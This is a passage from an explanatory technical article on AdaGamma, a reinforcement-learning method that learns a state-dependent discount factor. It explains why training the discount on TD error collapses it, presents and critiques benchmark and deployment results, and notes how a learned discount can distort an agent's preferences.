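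$$R+\gamma_\phi(s)\,(1-d)\,\hat v(s')$$

where $d$ is 1 if the episode ends and 0 otherwise. As in the product $\gamma_c\,c(s,a,s')$, one factor, $1-d$, belongs to the task. The network chooses the other to help the algorithm.

#### Why TD error is a bad guide

If the network is trained in the obvious way, to reduce the squared TD error, it can do so simply by choosing lower discounts. The discount is part of the target, and a lower one gives less weight to the next state. Suppose the reward is 0 and the next state is worth 90 or 110 with equal probability. The best estimate for the current state is $100\gamma$, which leaves an error of $\pm10\gamma$. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the mean squared error from 98 to 81, or by 17%, although the agent has learned nothing new about the future.

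Wang and colleagues observed this effect in a simulated navigation task with hazards. With training on TD error, the average discount across 2,048 states fell to 0.911, with a standard deviation of only 0.0014. Without extra penalties to keep the discounts away from the limits, the network output the lower limit of 0.9 everywhere.

In another version, Wang and colleagues updated the value estimates on half of each batch and trained the discount on the other half. The discount still fell to 0.9 in all three main tasks, which makes sense because the uncertainty about the next state is the same in both halves. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, this version scored 616, compared with 724 for a constant discount of 0.9 and 5,371 for the usual 0.99.

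#### Matching a longer return

AdaGamma instead uses a network to set the discount $\gamma_\phi(s)$ so as to bring the usual one-step target, $R+\gamma_\phi(s)\hat v(s')$, close to a second estimate of the same state's value. The second estimate adds up the next five rewards and the estimated value of the state after them, using a separate reference discount. The network can't change this estimate directly, so lowering $\gamma_\phi(s)$ no longer automatically reduces the error.

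For example, suppose the reference discount is 0.98 and every step gives a reward of 1, so the correct value is 50. If the estimates for later states are correct, the five-step return is also 50. The best discount then satisfies $1+50\gamma=50$, which gives 0.98. But if the estimate for the next state is 52, the best discount is $49/52$, or about 0.94, and if that estimate is 49.5, the best discount is about 0.99. The network's discount therefore compensates for errors in the estimate for the next state.

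If the value estimates were exact for the reference discount and the data came from the current policy, the reference discount would be the best choice in every state. Differences in the discount between states therefore mostly reflect the quality of the estimates and the data, not differences in what the designer wants.

In the navigation task, this objective kept the discounts varied, with an average of 0.971 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. The variation remained when Wang and colleagues removed all the extra penalties, which shows that the new objective prevents the collapse. The reward was only slightly higher, at 27.2 compared with 26.4 for training on TD error.

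#### How much the learned discount helps

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues compared AdaGamma with a constant discount of 0.99 and several other constants. The results with SAC, averaged over five runs, were:

| Task and measure | Constant 0.99 | Best constant tested | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, reward | 5,371 | 6,346 (at 0.98) | 6,908 |
| Ant, reward | 3,101 | 3,779 (at 0.975) | 4,130 |
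| Navigation, reward | 27.8 | 28.0 (at 0.98) | 28.3 |
| Navigation, cost of hazards | 52.5 | 46.5 (at 0.98) | 29.4 |

AdaGamma has the best average in every row. However, on Humanoid and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, replacing 0.99 with a better constant discount gives about two thirds of AdaGamma's improvement. AdaGamma still scores about 9% higher than the better constant on both. On Ant, that difference is 351 points, while AdaGamma's results had a standard deviation of 1,155.

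The reported spread on Humanoid is much smaller, around 20 points, but it may understate the real uncertainty. Raising the constant discount from 0.985 to 0.986 lowered the score by 220 points, and such a small change is unlikely to matter that much.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from varying the discount between states, but the average discounts make this doubtful for some tasks. In the main navigation experiment, the discount averaged 0.9989 and could not exceed 0.999, so its standard deviation was at most about 0.004. Although the discount was therefore nearly constant, the cost was 29.4, compared with 53.2 for a constant discount of 0.9989. These costs had standard deviations of 19 and 37 over only five runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

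The same problem appears with PPO instead of SAC. On Ant, the average discount was 0.9990, which is the upper limit. AdaGamma scored 1,172 and a constant discount of 0.999 scored 1,034, with standard deviations of about 190 for both. On Acrobot, a simpler task, AdaGamma did worse than ordinary PPO.

Wang and colleagues also tested AdaGamma on a live system that recommends coupons to customers of JD Logistics. They split about a million users evenly between AdaGamma and ordinary SAC for four weeks. AdaGamma led to more orders per user throughout, with almost the same overall spending on coupons. This is stronger evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't show whether a better constant discount would have done as well.

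#### A tuned discount can still change the task

An agent acts on the values that a learned discount produces, even if the discount is only a tool for the algorithm. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 on every step and can stay forever in either of two states. If the network gives the first state a discount of 0.9 and the second 0.999, staying is worth −10 in the first and −1,000 in the second. The agent would strongly prefer the first state, although the reward per step is the same in both.

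Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how much such changes in the discount can shift the action values, but it is too loose to help here. For rewards of at most 1, and without SAC's bonus, the bound allows action values under their range of discounts to differ by 9,000 from those under a constant discount of 0.99, even though no action value under that range can exceed 1,000.

The agent's preference is correct if a designer sets the low discount because later rewards matter less after that state, but it is a side effect if a network sets the discount low because a value estimate was unreliable. The algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to judge a learned discount by a measure that doesn't depend on it, such as the undiscounted total reward.
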